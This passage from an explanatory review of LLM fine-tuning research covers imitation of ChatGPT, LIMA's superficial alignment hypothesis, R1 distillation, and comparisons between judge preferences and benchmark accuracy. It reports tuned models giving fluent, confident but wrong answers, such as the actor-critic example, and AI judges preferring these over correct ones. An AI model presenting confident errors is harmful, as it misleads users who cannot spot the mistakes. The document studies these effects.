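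The results from the targeted data also suggest that a model can lose points against an answer key because of how it phrases its answers. ChatGPT generated 6,000 short questions and answers, modeled on ten real ones from the Natural Questions validation set. Training on them raised the 13-billion-parameter model's score from 20 to 27, closing 7 of the 11 points between the base model and ChatGPT. Because 6,000 questions cover very little of what people ask Google, most of the gain probably came from teaching LLaMA to produce short answers it had already partly learned, unless ChatGPT wrote many of the test questions by chance.

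### What the models copied

The researchers also measured how closely the imitation models' answers resembled ChatGPT's. ChatGPT's answers to the same prompt vary somewhat, so the researchers compared two of them to get a realistic upper limit for similarity.

| Measure | LLaMA, untuned | 20M tokens | 80M tokens | 150M tokens | ChatGPT against itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 67% | 81% | 83% |
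| Writes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 42% | 48% | 55% |
| Word overlap with ChatGPT's answer | 19.5 | 40.4 | 41.9 | 42.5 | 49.2 |
| Correlation in length | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% | 98% |

By 150 million tokens, the models were close to the ceiling on most of these measures. For example, the length of LLaMA's answers was almost unrelated to the length of ChatGPT's before tuning, but afterward LLaMA tended to write longer answers when ChatGPT did. The models also picked up some of ChatGPT's caution and produced less toxic text as the training data grew, so copying a style can be useful.

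In one of the paper's examples, an answer has all of these features but is still wrong. A user asks how actor-critic methods improve on REINFORCE, a basic method of reinforcement learning. In REINFORCE, a program tries a series of actions, adds up the reward, and makes those actions more likely if the total was high. Luck strongly affects the totals, so learning is noisy. Actor-critic methods add a critic, which learns to predict the reward. The program then learns from the difference between the actual and predicted reward, which removes much of the noise.

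ChatGPT gave an opening paragraph, three numbered points and a closing summary, and explained correctly that the critic reduces the variance. The imitation model's answer has the same shape, with four numbered points:

1. It claims that REINFORCE has a separate critic for each action. REINFORCE has no critic.
2. It claims that REINFORCE has a separate actor for each action. There is only one.
3. It claims that REINFORCE learns "the policy and actor" separately. These are two names for the same thing.
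4. It claims that REINFORCE chooses actions using the critic's estimate, which again does not exist.

The researchers called the answer completely inaccurate. That is slightly harsh, since the first sentence correctly describes actor-critic methods as combining a policy with a value estimate. But the four points contain nothing true about the difference, and someone new to the subject could not tell which of the two answers to trust.

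Gudibande and colleagues warned that imitation can encourage this kind of error. A model trained on answers containing facts that its base model lacks learns to guess. For example, if it has learned to explain technical differences in numbered lists but doesn't know the differences, it fills the list with guesses. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) supports the warning. It sorts facts by how reliably a model can already recall them, and finds that tuning on unknown facts makes the model forget some of those it knew.

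### Does style explain the ratings?

The researchers think crowd workers without expertise or much time judged the answers by their fluency, confidence and structure. The imitation models matched ChatGPT on all three, so the workers rated them as equals and missed the errors.

This is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate style. Unlike some later experiments, it did not change the tone or layout of an answer while keeping the content the same. Tuning also taught the models to stay on task, which is a good reason for people to prefer their answers.

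ChatGPT's answers had the same style as the imitation models' answers, so style could not have given the imitation models an advantage over ChatGPT and could at most have removed a disadvantage. For the workers to rate the two about equally, they must also have missed differences in accuracy, or there must have been few differences to notice.

The study's data can't distinguish these two possibilities, because the 70% and the 15% come from different questions. The paper reports no fact-check of the 255 rated answers. In a sample of 50 ShareGPT requests, the researchers classed 31% as asking for a piece of writing and only 16% as general questions. If the test requests were similar, many of them gave the models few chances to get a fact wrong, and an imitation model's answer may really have been about as good as ChatGPT's. The actor-critic answer shows that serious errors occurred, but the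 researchers chose it as an illustration, so it isn't evidence of how common such errors were.

Two of the study's results also complicate the explanation. Ratings and test scores both rose with the size of the base model, so the judges noticed more than style. Larger models may also have been better mimics, but the style table does not compare models of different sizes, only different amounts of data. Between 20 million and 150 million tokens, the models' use of lists rose from 50% to 81% while the ratings barely moved. Lists alone do not seem to have won many votes, unless falling accuracy canceled out their effect. Tone fits the explanation better, since it had already reached its ceiling at 20 million tokens, about where the ratings leveled off.

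The study is strong evidence that a model can earn high ratings without gaining any knowledge, but weaker evidence that style caused those ratings.

### What this says about LIMA

The imitation sets differed from small curated sets like LIMA's. The answers in LIMA's training data come to about 0.7 million tokens, and the largest imitation set had roughly 200 times as many. The smallest had only 0.3 million, but the study measured style only for sets of 20 million tokens or more. LIMA also learned mostly from human-written answers, and its base model was five times the size of the largest one in the Berkeley study. The study did not measure LIMA's accuracy.

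The findings may apply to LIMA by analogy. If 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's answers taught LLaMA a new way of writing but few new facts, a thousand examples are unlikely to have taught it more facts. And if crowd workers overlooked errors in confident, well-organized answers from one tuned LLaMA, they could have overlooked them in LIMA's answers too. The second inference is less certain because LIMA didn't copy its opponents' style, so the difference in style could have won or lost votes directly.

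Both groups thought that a model's knowledge comes mainly from pretraining. Gudibande and colleagues described tuning as a "lightweight method to train the model to extract its own knowledge", which is close to the superficial alignment hypothesis. But the groups interpreted good ratings differently. Zhou and colleagues took them as a sign that a well-pretrained model needs little else, while Gudibande and colleagues concluded that LLaMA still lacked much of ChatGPT's knowledge and that ratings were a poor way to detect this gap.

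### Imitating the working as well as the answer

The first version of the paper called imitation "a false promise" and argued that, with current methods, only a better base model or an unwieldy amount of imitation data could close the gap with ChatGPT. The conference version makes the milder claim that merely adding more imitation data will not close it. Both versions limit the finding to tasks that the training data barely covers, and the targeted experiments show why that limit matters.

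Researchers could also improve the training data by including explanations, since a finished answer to a math problem shows little of how to reach it. Microsoft's Orca, released in June 2023, was an early attempt to do this, using step-by-step explanations from GPT-4.

The Chinese company DeepSeek had the clearest success, which it reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out long working before it answers. DeepSeek trained it with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. The company then used R1 to produce about 800,000 examples, more than three quarters of them in math, code, science and logic. It tuned six smaller models on these examples without reinforcement learning. Training a smaller model on a stronger one's output is called distillation.

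Imitation transferred a great deal of ability in DeepSeek's tests on the 2024 AIME, a math competition exam for strong American high-school students in which every answer is a whole number. The distilled 7-billion-parameter model solved 55.5% of the problems and the 32-billion-parameter one solved 72.6%, compared with 79.8% for R1 and 9.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. When DeepSeek instead applied large-scale reinforcement learning directly to a 32-billion-parameter base model, that model solved only 47.0%.

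These figures compare the students with GPT-4o rather than with the model they started from, so they alone don't show how much the students gained. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) compared a student with its starting model in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*. They tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 17,000 of R1's solutions, and its AIME score rose from 16.7% to 56.7%. The exam has only 30 problems, so that is a rise from 5 correct answers to 17, but the model's scores on four other math and coding tests also rose.

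They then took 4,618 correct solutions from another reasoning model, QwQ, and damaged them in different ways to find out what the model was learning from its training data.

| Training solutions | Average on four math tests |
|---|---|
| None (the model before this training) | 56.7 |
| Correct and unchanged | 66.3 |
| Replaced with solutions that reach a wrong answer | 63.1 |
| Half of all digits replaced at random | 64.2 |
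| All sentences with phrases like "wait" removed | 63.0 |
| Two thirds of the steps shuffled | 57.2 |
| Two thirds of the steps deleted | 53.5 |

Wrong answers and nonsensical arithmetic in the solutions did little harm, but disrupting the order of the steps removed nearly all of the gain. The model apparently learned to try an approach, check it and go back when it failed, and it could learn this even from solutions with wrong details.

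The last row resembles the 2023 result. After training on solutions with most of their steps missing, the model imitated the style of reasoning, using phrases like "wait" 45 times as often as before and writing nine times as much, but its accuracy fell. When the steps were intact, the same kind of imitation did make the model better at math. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) likewise found that a distilled model's choice of words resembled R1's, and suggested that it had picked up a more effective style of reasoning. Style and ability are hard to separate here because the way a solution unfolds partly determines whether it succeeds.

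Distilled models still copy their teacher imperfectly. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared six models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 with instruction-tuned versions of the same models on six kinds of reasoning problem. Average accuracy was 90.0% with distillation and 85.7% without it. R1 wrote more on problems that took people longer, with a correlation of 0.64. The correlation was only 0.34 for the distilled models, lower than the 0.53 for the models without distillation. The distilled models also used about 2.4 times as many tokens per correct answer as those models, and seemed to have learned to write more without learning when it was worthwhile. However, human reaction time is an unusual benchmark, and six models distilled from one teacher are a small sample.

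### What still holds in 2026

The part of the 2023 conclusion about facts has held up best. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested four of DeepSeek's distilled models on two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and the much harder SimpleQA. A language model checked each response against the correct answer and could accept different wordings, so phrasing should matter less than it did on Natural Questions. The next table shows the results alongside the AIME scores DeepSeek reported.

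| Distilled model | AIME 2024 | SimpleQA, before → after | TriviaQA, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 14B | 69.7% | 5.1% → 5.2% | 64.3% → 58.6% |
| Qwen 32B | 72.6% | 9.7% → 7.4% | 64.1% → 63.0% |
| Llama 8B | 50.4% | 7.2% → 3.9% | 63.2% → 47.2% |
| Llama 70B | 70.0% | 21.9% → 16.9% | 74.1% → 75.2% |

R1 scored 28.5% on SimpleQA and 79.0% on TriviaQA. The models trained on its outputs became strong at competition math but gained little or none of its advantage in factual knowledge, and most lost some of the knowledge they already had. Since the training data was mostly math and code, this fits the 2023 finding that imitation helps on tasks the data covers heavily and helps little on others.

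The confident tone has also persisted. *Thinking Out Loud* (2025) found that reasoning models declined to answer factual questions much less often than ordinary instruction-tuned models, without a significant gain in accuracy. Small reasoning models were often worse at estimating how likely their answers were to be correct, particularly those trained only on examples.

Other kinds of training can improve factual answers. Yao and colleagues found that R1 and three other models trained with both example-based tuning and reinforcement learning did somewhat better on both sets of questions than their non-reasoning counterparts. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), reinforcement learning raised exact-match accuracy on one set of factual questions from 7.5% to 17.0%, more than tuning on correct reasoning did. But a recall score rose only from 25.5% to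 27.6%, so part of the improvement may again be in how the model phrased its answers. The training drew on facts the model had already stored, and the 2023 claim that a model's knowledge comes mainly from pretraining still looks right.

DeepSeek's results also support the claim that preference ratings can diverge from accuracy. R1-Zero, an early version of R1, was trained by reinforcement learning alone. Its answers were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. The final R1 started from the same base model but also trained on well-written examples and on a reward for answers that people would like. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 87.6%, against 24.7% for R1-Zero. Yet the two models scored almost the same on AIME (79.8% and 77.9%) and SimpleQA (30.1% and 30.3%), and R1 did slightly worse on a set of graduate-level science questions. R1 was better at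 coding and at following instructions, and a readable answer in one language is more useful, so there were good reasons to prefer its answers. But anyone who relied on the win rates would have greatly overestimated how much more R1 knew.

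## The same models scored by judges and by answer keys

The Berkeley study's ratings and test scores came from different questions, so it could not show whether the judges had missed errors or the answers had contained few. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* comes closer to settling this by scoring the same models on the same questions with both judges and answer keys. Two studies from 2023 compare the two kinds of score across a wider range of training sets, and their results are more mixed.

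### A math test with two winners

The researchers tuned the base version of Llama-3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples, and tuned separate copies on 1,000 examples of a single task, either GSM8K's word problems or "multihop" questions, which take two steps to answer. One multihop question asks what government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. The model must identify Shirley Temple as the actress and then recall that she became Chief of Protocol. After measuring accuracy, the researchers had GPT-4o choose between the two models' answers, using the prompt from the LIMA study.

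| Test | Measure | Tuned on LIMA | Tuned on the task | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Correct answers | 14.7% | 46.5% | |
| | GPT-4o's preference | 84.4% | 0.24% | 14.2% |
| Multihop | Correct answers | 21% | 36% | |
| | GPT-4o's preference | 20% | 57% | 23% |

On GSM8K, the LIMA version solved about one problem in seven, yet GPT-4o preferred its answer more than five times out of six.

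A scarcity of errors cannot explain this. The two models' accuracy differs by 31.8 points, so on at least 31.8% of the problems the task-tuned model was right and the LIMA version was wrong. The LIMA version failed to win only 15.6% of the comparisons. Even if all of those were problems that only the task-tuned model solved, GPT-4o must have chosen a wrong answer over a right one on at least

$$31.8\% - 15.6\% = 16.2\%$$

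of the problems, which is more than 200 of the 1,319 in the test. The real number is probably higher. It could be lower if the scoring software missed some correct answers because the LIMA version phrased them unexpectedly, but that model's true accuracy would have to be about 31%, twice the reported figure, for the minimum to fall to zero.

The preference figures for GSM8K add up to only 98.8%, and the paper does not explain the missing 1.2%. GPT-4o may have returned some unusable verdicts, or one of the figures may be a misprint. The task-tuned model's 0.24% is suspicious, since three problems out of 1,319 would be 0.23% and four would be 0.30%. None of this affects the conclusion much, because even if the task-tuned model had won every missing comparison, its share would be only 1.4%.

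The format of the task-tuned answers matters more. In one training example, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. The reference answer starts with the question "How many clips did Natalia sell in May?", followed by two asterisks and a terse calculation. It does the same for the total, then ends with four hash marks and the number 72. Someone who had asked for help with the problem would find this odd. The LIMA version wrote like a chatbot. GPT-4o was therefore often choosing between a readable wrong answer and a strange-looking right one, under instructions that did not mention accuracy. A fairer test would have put the correct solutions into ordinary prose first. The result probably exaggerates how much accuracy a judge will give up for a pleasant style.

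On the multihop questions, GPT-4o preferred the more accurate model by almost three to one. The task-tuned answers were also easier to read here. They began "Let's answer this step-by-step", worked through two short questions, and finished with a sentence giving the final answer. Their readability might be why GPT-4o's preference matched the accuracy scores this time, but the two tasks differ in too many ways to be sure.

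The multihop result is also less solid. It rests on 100 questions, and the 15-point gap in accuracy has a margin of error of roughly 12 points. GPT-4o graded the accuracy as well, this time with the correct answer in front of it, and the researchers told it to fail any reply that offered related material without answering. So the two measures were not fully independent. (The sample training answer printed in the paper is itself wrong: it makes Shirley Temple Chief of Staff.)

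### LIMA's examples against 56,200 others

Jha, Havens and colleagues (2023), in *LIMIT*, ran a similar comparison with two base models from the company MosaicML, MPT-7B and MPT-30B. They tuned each model separately on LIMA's examples and on a much larger set that MosaicML had designed to make models do well on standard benchmarks (59,300 examples for MPT-7B and 56,200 for MPT-30B). They also tried small random samples of the larger sets, and mixtures of those samples with LIMA.

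They scored the models on 34 benchmarks and adjusted for guessing, so that 0 is what a guesser would get and 1 is perfect. A model that gets 30% on a test where guessing gives 25% scores

$$\frac{0.30 - 0.25}{1 - 0.25} \approx 0.067$$

The researchers measured preferences by having GPT-4 compare answers to LIMA's 300 test requests. GPT-4 had to pick a winner, and the researchers averaged the results over three sets of answers.

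| Base model | Tuned on | All benchmarks | World knowledge | Reading comprehension | GPT-4 prefers the LIMA-only version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPT-7B | Nothing | 0.333 | 0.356 | 0.380 | |
| | LIMA only | 0.341 | 0.373 | 0.372 | |
| | 5,000 of the larger set | 0.356 | 0.381 | 0.417 | 59.1% |
| | All 59,300 | 0.360 | 0.400 | 0.434 | 54.7% |
| | LIMA + the 5,000 | 0.349 | 0.392 | 0.407 | 34.9% |
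| MPT-30B | Nothing | 0.429 | 0.491 | 0.484 | |
| | LIMA only | 0.439 | 0.510 | 0.456 | |
| | 1,000 of the larger set | 0.466 | 0.494 | 0.582 | 79.5% |
| | All 56,200 | 0.461 | 0.487 | 0.602 | 60.7% |
| | LIMA + the 1,000 | 0.452 | 0.495 | 0.512 | 53.3% |

At both sizes, GPT-4 preferred the LIMA version to the one tuned on the full set, but the full-set version scored higher on the benchmarks. The 30B preference is large enough to trust, but the 7B preference is weak, since 54.7% on 300 requests has a margin of error of up to 6 points.

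The 30B benchmark result is less damaging to LIMA than it sounds, because reading comprehension accounts for the entire gap. On the other four categories combined, the LIMA version scored slightly higher, at 0.435 to 0.426, and it had the highest world-knowledge score of any MPT-30B model in the table. The larger set contains many long passages followed by questions, which is the format of a reading-comprehension test. The scoring rules may have contributed too. On questions with short answers, the software gave credit only if the response began with the correct answer, so a model that opened with a courteous sentence got no credit. LIMA's examples train a model to write such sentences, and tuning on them lowered MPT-30B's reading-comprehension score from 0.484 to 0.456. The 7B model is a better example of a preferred model with less knowledge, because its LIMA version also scored lower on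 world knowledge, at 0.373 to 0.400.

LIMA's creators had also written the test requests, which could have given LIMA its advantage with GPT-4. Jha and colleagues therefore repeated the comparisons with 300 requests from the test portion of the larger 30B set, and GPT-4 still preferred the LIMA versions to those tuned only on the larger sets. It even preferred the 30B model tuned only on LIMA to the one tuned on the mixture, 66.9% of the time. Many of these requests have right answers, since they lean toward reading comprehension, math problems and database queries, but the researchers didn't check which of the compared answers were correct.

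A model tuned on 1,000 random examples from the larger set matched the benchmark average of one tuned on all 56,200. But when GPT-4 judged their responses against LIMA's, LIMA beat the model tuned on 1,000 examples 79.5% of the time and the model tuned on the full set 60.7% of the time. Benchmark scores therefore leveled off early while preferences kept improving, the opposite of the pattern in the imitation experiments. It is hard to say in general whether benchmark scores or preferences need more data to level off.

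Models tuned on a mix of LIMA and a sample of the larger set did fairly well with both judges and answer keys. The 7B model beat its LIMA-only version in 65.1% of comparisons and the 30B model won 46.7%, while both recovered about half of the gap in benchmark scores. A developer therefore doesn't have to choose between pleasing judges and passing tests, at least at this scale. However, the researchers trained each model only once, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

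Jha and colleagues noticed that the LIMA models tended to write longer answers with bullet points, but did not test whether this swayed GPT-4.

### Twelve datasets and one base model

Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, tuned the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on each of twelve public datasets and on two mixtures. They tested the models on benchmarks including MMLU, GSM8K, TyDiQA (questions in several languages) and HumanEval (programming). They also had GPT-4 compare the models' answers on AlpacaEval with text-davinci-003's. The next table shows some of the results. The mixture in its last row combines seven of the datasets, including the first, second, fourth and fifth listed.

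| Tuned on | MMLU | GSM8K | TyDiQA | HumanEval | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.3 | 14.5 | 43.2 | 28.6 | |
| FLAN V2 | 50.6 | 20.0 | 47.2 | 16.8 | 3.2% |
| Worked reasoning (CoT) | 44.2 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 23.7 | 6.0% |
| Alpaca | 45.0 | 9.5 | 31.1 | 29.9 | 21.9% |
| GPT4-Alpaca | 46.9 | 16.5 | 23.5 | 36.6 | 63.1% |
| ShareGPT | 49.3 | 27.0 | 30.5 | 34.1 | 70.5% |
| Human and GPT mixture | 49.3 | 40.5 | 45.6 | 35.9 | 56.5% |

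FLAN V2 is a collection of older language-processing datasets rewritten as instructions, with answers that average 31 tokens. Replies in the ShareGPT conversations average 358 tokens. The model tuned on FLAN V2 scores slightly higher on MMLU than the one tuned on ShareGPT, but their win rates differ greatly.

The models GPT-4 compared differed in ability. The ShareGPT model solved twice as many programming problems as the FLAN V2 model, and training on FLAN V2 had made LLaMA worse at programming. The FLAN V2 model was trained to answer in a phrase or a single sentence, so it is also bad at writing itineraries and cover letters, and its low win rate is at least partly deserved.

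Across all twelve datasets, the published scores give a correlation of only about 0.2 between win rate and MMLU, and about the same for GSM8K. The correlation is roughly 0.7 for HumanEval and −0.8 for TyDiQA. Twelve points are not many, but preferences clearly did not have one consistent relationship with "the benchmarks". The negative figure for TyDiQA may be partly an effect of scoring, which measures word overlap with a short reference answer and so penalizes a long reply. Wang and colleagues suggest that models forgot some of their other languages during tuning, which is also possible. (They also found that the win rates closely tracked how many different tokens the answers contained.)

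Alpaca and GPT4-Alpaca make a cleaner comparison because they were trained on the same 52,000 requests and differ only in the answers, which text-davinci-003 wrote for Alpaca and GPT-4 wrote for GPT4-Alpaca. Training on GPT-4's answers instead raised MMLU by 2 points and GSM8K by 7, but tripled the win rate. GPT-4's answers were longer and presumably better, so this comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of style.

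Wang and colleagues disagreed with Gudibande and colleagues' view that imitation data teaches little besides style. Tuning on ShareGPT, which is mostly imitation data, raised MMLU by 7 points, and they argued that a sufficiently varied imitation set can bring large improvements. But that gain was measured without examples in the prompt. Their appendix shows that when the prompt included five sample questions with answers, the base model scored 46.4 and the ShareGPT model 47.7, a gain of only 1.3 points. Most of the original gain apparently came from the model learning how to take the test, which a few examples in the prompt could also teach it. Tuning on FLAN V2 still gave a gain of almost 5 points when the prompt had examples.

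### When acceptability and preference disagree

Wang and colleagues also recruited 18 researchers and students to judge answers to 332 of the AlpacaEval requests. The raters first marked each answer on its own as acceptable or not, then compared answers in pairs. An acceptable answer had to do what the request asked, with no repetition or significant errors. The raters could search the web to check facts, which most crowd workers in the other studies had no particular reason to do.

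Two models ranked in opposite orders when scored by judges and by answer keys: the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA tuned on the mixture of human-written and GPT-written data, and the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA tuned only on the human-written part.

| | 7B, human and GPT data | 65B, human data only |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 44.8 | 60.4 |
| GSM8K | 25.0 | 60.0 |
| HumanEval | 29.1 | 44.6 |
| Win rate, judged by GPT-4 | 48.6% | 43.4% |
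| More often acceptable to people | | ✓ |

GPT-4 preferred a model that was far weaker on all of these tests and whose answers people found acceptable less often. Wang and colleagues suggest that the larger model's answers were more often acceptable, "if not high-quality". This is plausible, because a short, correct, dull answer passes a yes-or-no check but may lose a comparison to a fuller answer that contains a mistake.

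The reversal is suggestive but not conclusive. Each model was compared with text-davinci-003, not with the other model, and the 5-point difference in win rate is about the size of its margin of error. The acceptability check used fewer than half of the requests behind the win rates. GPT-4 judged which response was better, while people judged acceptability, so the change of question may not explain the reversal. People agreed with one another fairly well, giving the same verdict on acceptability 84% of the time.

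The measures do agree when base models differ greatly. Among models trained on the full mixture, the 65-billion-parameter one scored higher than the 7-billion one with human judges, with GPT-4 and on the benchmarks. ChatGPT scored higher still on all three.

### Missed errors or missed usefulness?

These conflicts may arise because judges overlook mistakes, or because tests with answer keys leave out much of what makes an answer useful. Both explanations are true to some extent, and the evidence from the three studies is mixed.

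GSM8K is the clearest case of missed errors, since a word problem has one correct answer and almost nothing else about the reply matters if that answer is wrong. The judge, GPT-4o, could presumably have solved most of the problems it misjudged, since the earlier GPT-4 solved 92.5% of GSM8K problems in Wang and colleagues' tests. Either it did not work them out, or its verdict depended little on whether the answer was correct. The acceptability result fits this explanation too, because the raters were told to look for errors and had the means to find them.

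The model tuned on FLAN V2 is the clearest case of a benchmark failing to measure usefulness. It had the best MMLU score of the fourteen models, but hardly anyone would want it as an assistant. The benchmark gap between the two 30B models in LIMIT may be another example, since much of the gap depends on short answers to questions about a passage.

In other cases the two measures test different skills. The model tuned on Wang and colleagues' mixture of human and GPT data matched the ShareGPT model on MMLU and solved more GSM8K problems (40.5% against 27.0%), but had a lower win rate. If few AlpacaEval requests involve arithmetic, even a perfect judge would not have rewarded this advantage, and changing the requests would help more than improving the judge.

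This limits how far the GSM8K result applies to LIMA's 43% better-or-equal rate against GPT-4. Most of LIMA's test prompts were requests for advice, recipes or pieces of writing, where a judge has fewer outright errors to miss and good reason to care about presentation. But the result does show that a judge can prefer a fluent model to one that is right three times as often, so the 43% is not evidence about accuracy.

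### Small training sets that raised accuracy

A few hundred examples can improve test scores as well as votes, if they are the right ones. In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a 32-billion-parameter model, on 817 math problems with detailed solutions. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) tuned the same model on 1,000 questions, mostly in math and science, with solutions from one of Google's Gemini models. The two groups measured the model's initial scores differently.

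| Test | Before LIMO | After 817 examples | Before s1 | After 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 16.5% | 57.1% | 26.7% | 50.0% |
| MATH500, competition problems | 79.4% | 94.8% | 84.0% | 92.6% |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 48.0% | 66.7% | 49.0% | 56.6% |

These gains are large, and they don't depend on a judge's taste in prose. The abstract of LIMO makes the improvement on AIME look even larger by reporting it as 6.5% to 57.1%. The 6.5% is the score of the same Qwen model after Ye and colleagues tuned it on 100,000 ordinary math solutions, which made it much worse. The rise that matters is from 16.5%, the model's score before that tuning. The LIMO model also did well on problems it could not have seen. GAIR-NLP's *LIMO* (2025), the project's code repository, reports 44.6% on the 2025 AIME, which was held after Qwen2.5 came out.

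Both groups selected their examples carefully. Ye and colleagues began with tens of millions of problems and discarded those that existing models solved easily. They kept solutions that spelled out the difficult steps and checked intermediate results. In a separate experiment with 500 problems, a model trained on the best-written solutions scored about 15 points higher on AIME than one trained on the most cursory solutions. Muennighoff and colleagues chose their 1,000 examples from a pool of 59,000. They found that training on the whole pool brought no substantial further gain, while training on 1,000 examples chosen at random did much worse.

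An automatic grader marked only 53.6% of the solutions in the s1 examples as correct. Muennighoff and colleagues kept the wrong ones because they wanted the model to learn the process of reasoning. As with the damaged solutions in the distillation experiments, the model seems to have learned to work at length and check its work. After training, the researchers extended its reasoning further by preventing it from stopping and adding the word "Wait", which raised its AIME score from 50.0% to 56.7%.

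Ye and colleagues present their result as evidence that LIMA's claim also holds for reasoning. To support this, they tuned an older model of the same size, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on the same 817 examples, and it scored only 10.0% on AIME and 60.4% on MATH500. Qwen2.5 was pretrained on more and better math, so the comparison suggests that a small set can only bring out abilities a model already has. But both Qwen models had already been through the developer's own instruction tuning, which probably also improved between versions. So LIMO and s1 show that a small set can do a lot for a model that has already had extensive post-training, whereas the superficial alignment hypothesis is about models that have had none.

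In their study of task complexity, Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested three models after their first stage of training, before any instruction tuning. These solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the largest of them, Olmo3 32B, to 72.2%. Programs this short mostly work by adding a prompt with a few examples or instructions. The prompt is compressed using the model's own predictions, so text the model predicts well takes up very little space.

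No one could teach arithmetic from scratch in 545 bytes, so the model must already have been able to solve most of these problems. Its starting score was low because it failed to lay out a solution and finish with an answer. As with Natural Questions, scoring a model against an answer key can seriously underestimate its ability.

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure how much of a gain in accuracy comes from restyling. They took a Llama 2 base model and trained only its last layer, which turns the model's internal state into a choice of next word, to match the word choices of Llama 2-Chat, Meta's fully tuned version.

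| Llama 2 version | GSM8K, 7B | GSM8K, 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.7% | 6.6% |
| Tuned on LIMA's data | 5.8% | 11.4% |
| Base model with a new last layer | 14.0% | 22.6% |
| Llama 2-Chat | 23.0% | 32.4% |

The new last layer recovered a little over half of the full improvement. In one example, a customer buys three dozen donuts at $68 a dozen, two dozen cupcakes at $80 and six dozen cheesecakes at $55. The base model added up the three prices and ignored the quantities. With the new layer, the model started in the right style by writing that it would find the cost of each item, and this led it to the right method. It correctly got $204, $160 and $330, but added them up to $894 instead of $694.

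Tuning on LIMA's data helped much less, which is consistent with Llama-3's low GSM8K score. The models learned from LIMA's examples to write like an assistant, but not in the way that helps with word problems.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues object to Chen and colleagues' definition because superficial changes need not be confined to the last layer. They also found that tuning this layer was an inefficient way to adapt a model, and that much shorter programs reached higher accuracy. The figure of "a little over half" therefore applies to one method, and the share of the gain that comes from easily accessible ability could well be larger.

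### Why a biased evaluation does not refute the hypothesis

If judges reward style, the votes that Zhou and colleagues collected are poor evidence for the superficial alignment hypothesis, but the hypothesis may still be true. It predicts the conflict between votes and test scores, because a model that had learned only style should win more votes while its test scores stayed about the same.

Llama-3 scored 14.7% on GSM8K after tuning on LIMA's data, while the same base model scored 46.5% after tuning on a different set of 1,000 examples. This shows that not every set of a thousand good examples brings out everything a model can do. It does not refute the hypothesis either, since a defender can reply that the ability was there all along and LIMA's examples were the wrong ones to reveal it.

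Refuting the superficial alignment hypothesis would require a case in which tuning supplied something the base model lacked. "Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis" looked for such a case in three ways.

They first tuned models on increasing amounts of data. For Llama-3 8B on GSM8K, a curve of the form

$$P = 19.47 \times D^{1/7.66}$$

fits the results, where $P$ is the percentage of correct answers and $D$ the number of examples. It gives about 36% for 100 examples, 48% for 1,000 and 62% for the full 7,500. Every doubling of the data improves the score by about a tenth of its value. The researchers concluded that a small set does not exhaust what tuning can do. Vergara-Browne and colleagues accept this but don't think the hypothesis ever required it, since their version asks only that small adaptations reach *high* performance, not the best possible. The two groups mostly disagree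 about what the hypothesis says, not about how models behave.

The researchers then had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of mistake. Formatting mistakes mostly disappeared after 100 examples, while reasoning mistakes kept declining as the training set grew. This is decent evidence that the later gains came from more than better formatting. It is weaker evidence that the model acquired a new ability, since it could have been learning to use an existing one more reliably.

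Finally, they tested knowledge directly with questions about 100 news events from after Llama-3 8B's training data ended. The base model answered 8 correctly. After being tuned on the same questions with their answers, it got 65 right. It had trained on those questions, so a harder test was whether it could use the facts to answer new ones, such as naming the father of the artist with the most-streamed song of 2023 on Spotify. Its score on these rose from 12 to 37. A version that had first practiced multihop reasoning on older facts went from 27 to 55.

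So tuning can add knowledge and make a model better at using what it has just learned. That rules out the strictest reading of the hypothesis, in which everything comes from pretraining. But Zhou and colleagues wrote "almost entirely", and a hundred facts are a tiny addition to what Llama-3 had already learned. The researchers also had to supply each fact in its own example, whereas LIMA's examples all taught the same style.

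## Experiments that change style or accuracy on purpose

The comparisons so far were between whole models, which often differed in both accuracy and style, as on GSM8K, so the verdicts don't show how much each difference mattered. To test a single feature, an experimenter can change only that feature in an answer and check whether the verdict changes. If everything else stays the same, the edit must have caused any change in the verdict.

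That condition is hard to meet. Halving an answer usually removes information as well as words, and a model told to sound unsure may also give less information.

### Twelve versions of each answer

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) used 40 of the 80 questions from the Vicuna evaluation, leaving out those on math, coding, estimation and creative writing so that anyone could judge the answers. GPT-4 wrote 12 answers to each question, one of about 100 words and one of about 50 for each of six types. One type was correct. Three types had deliberate factual errors, with one minor error in the first, about three minor errors in the second and about three major errors in the third. The last two types were factually correct but imitated learners of English, one with a few spelling mistakes and the other with at least five serious grammar mistakes. The researchers read every answer and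 edited those that didn't meet their specification.

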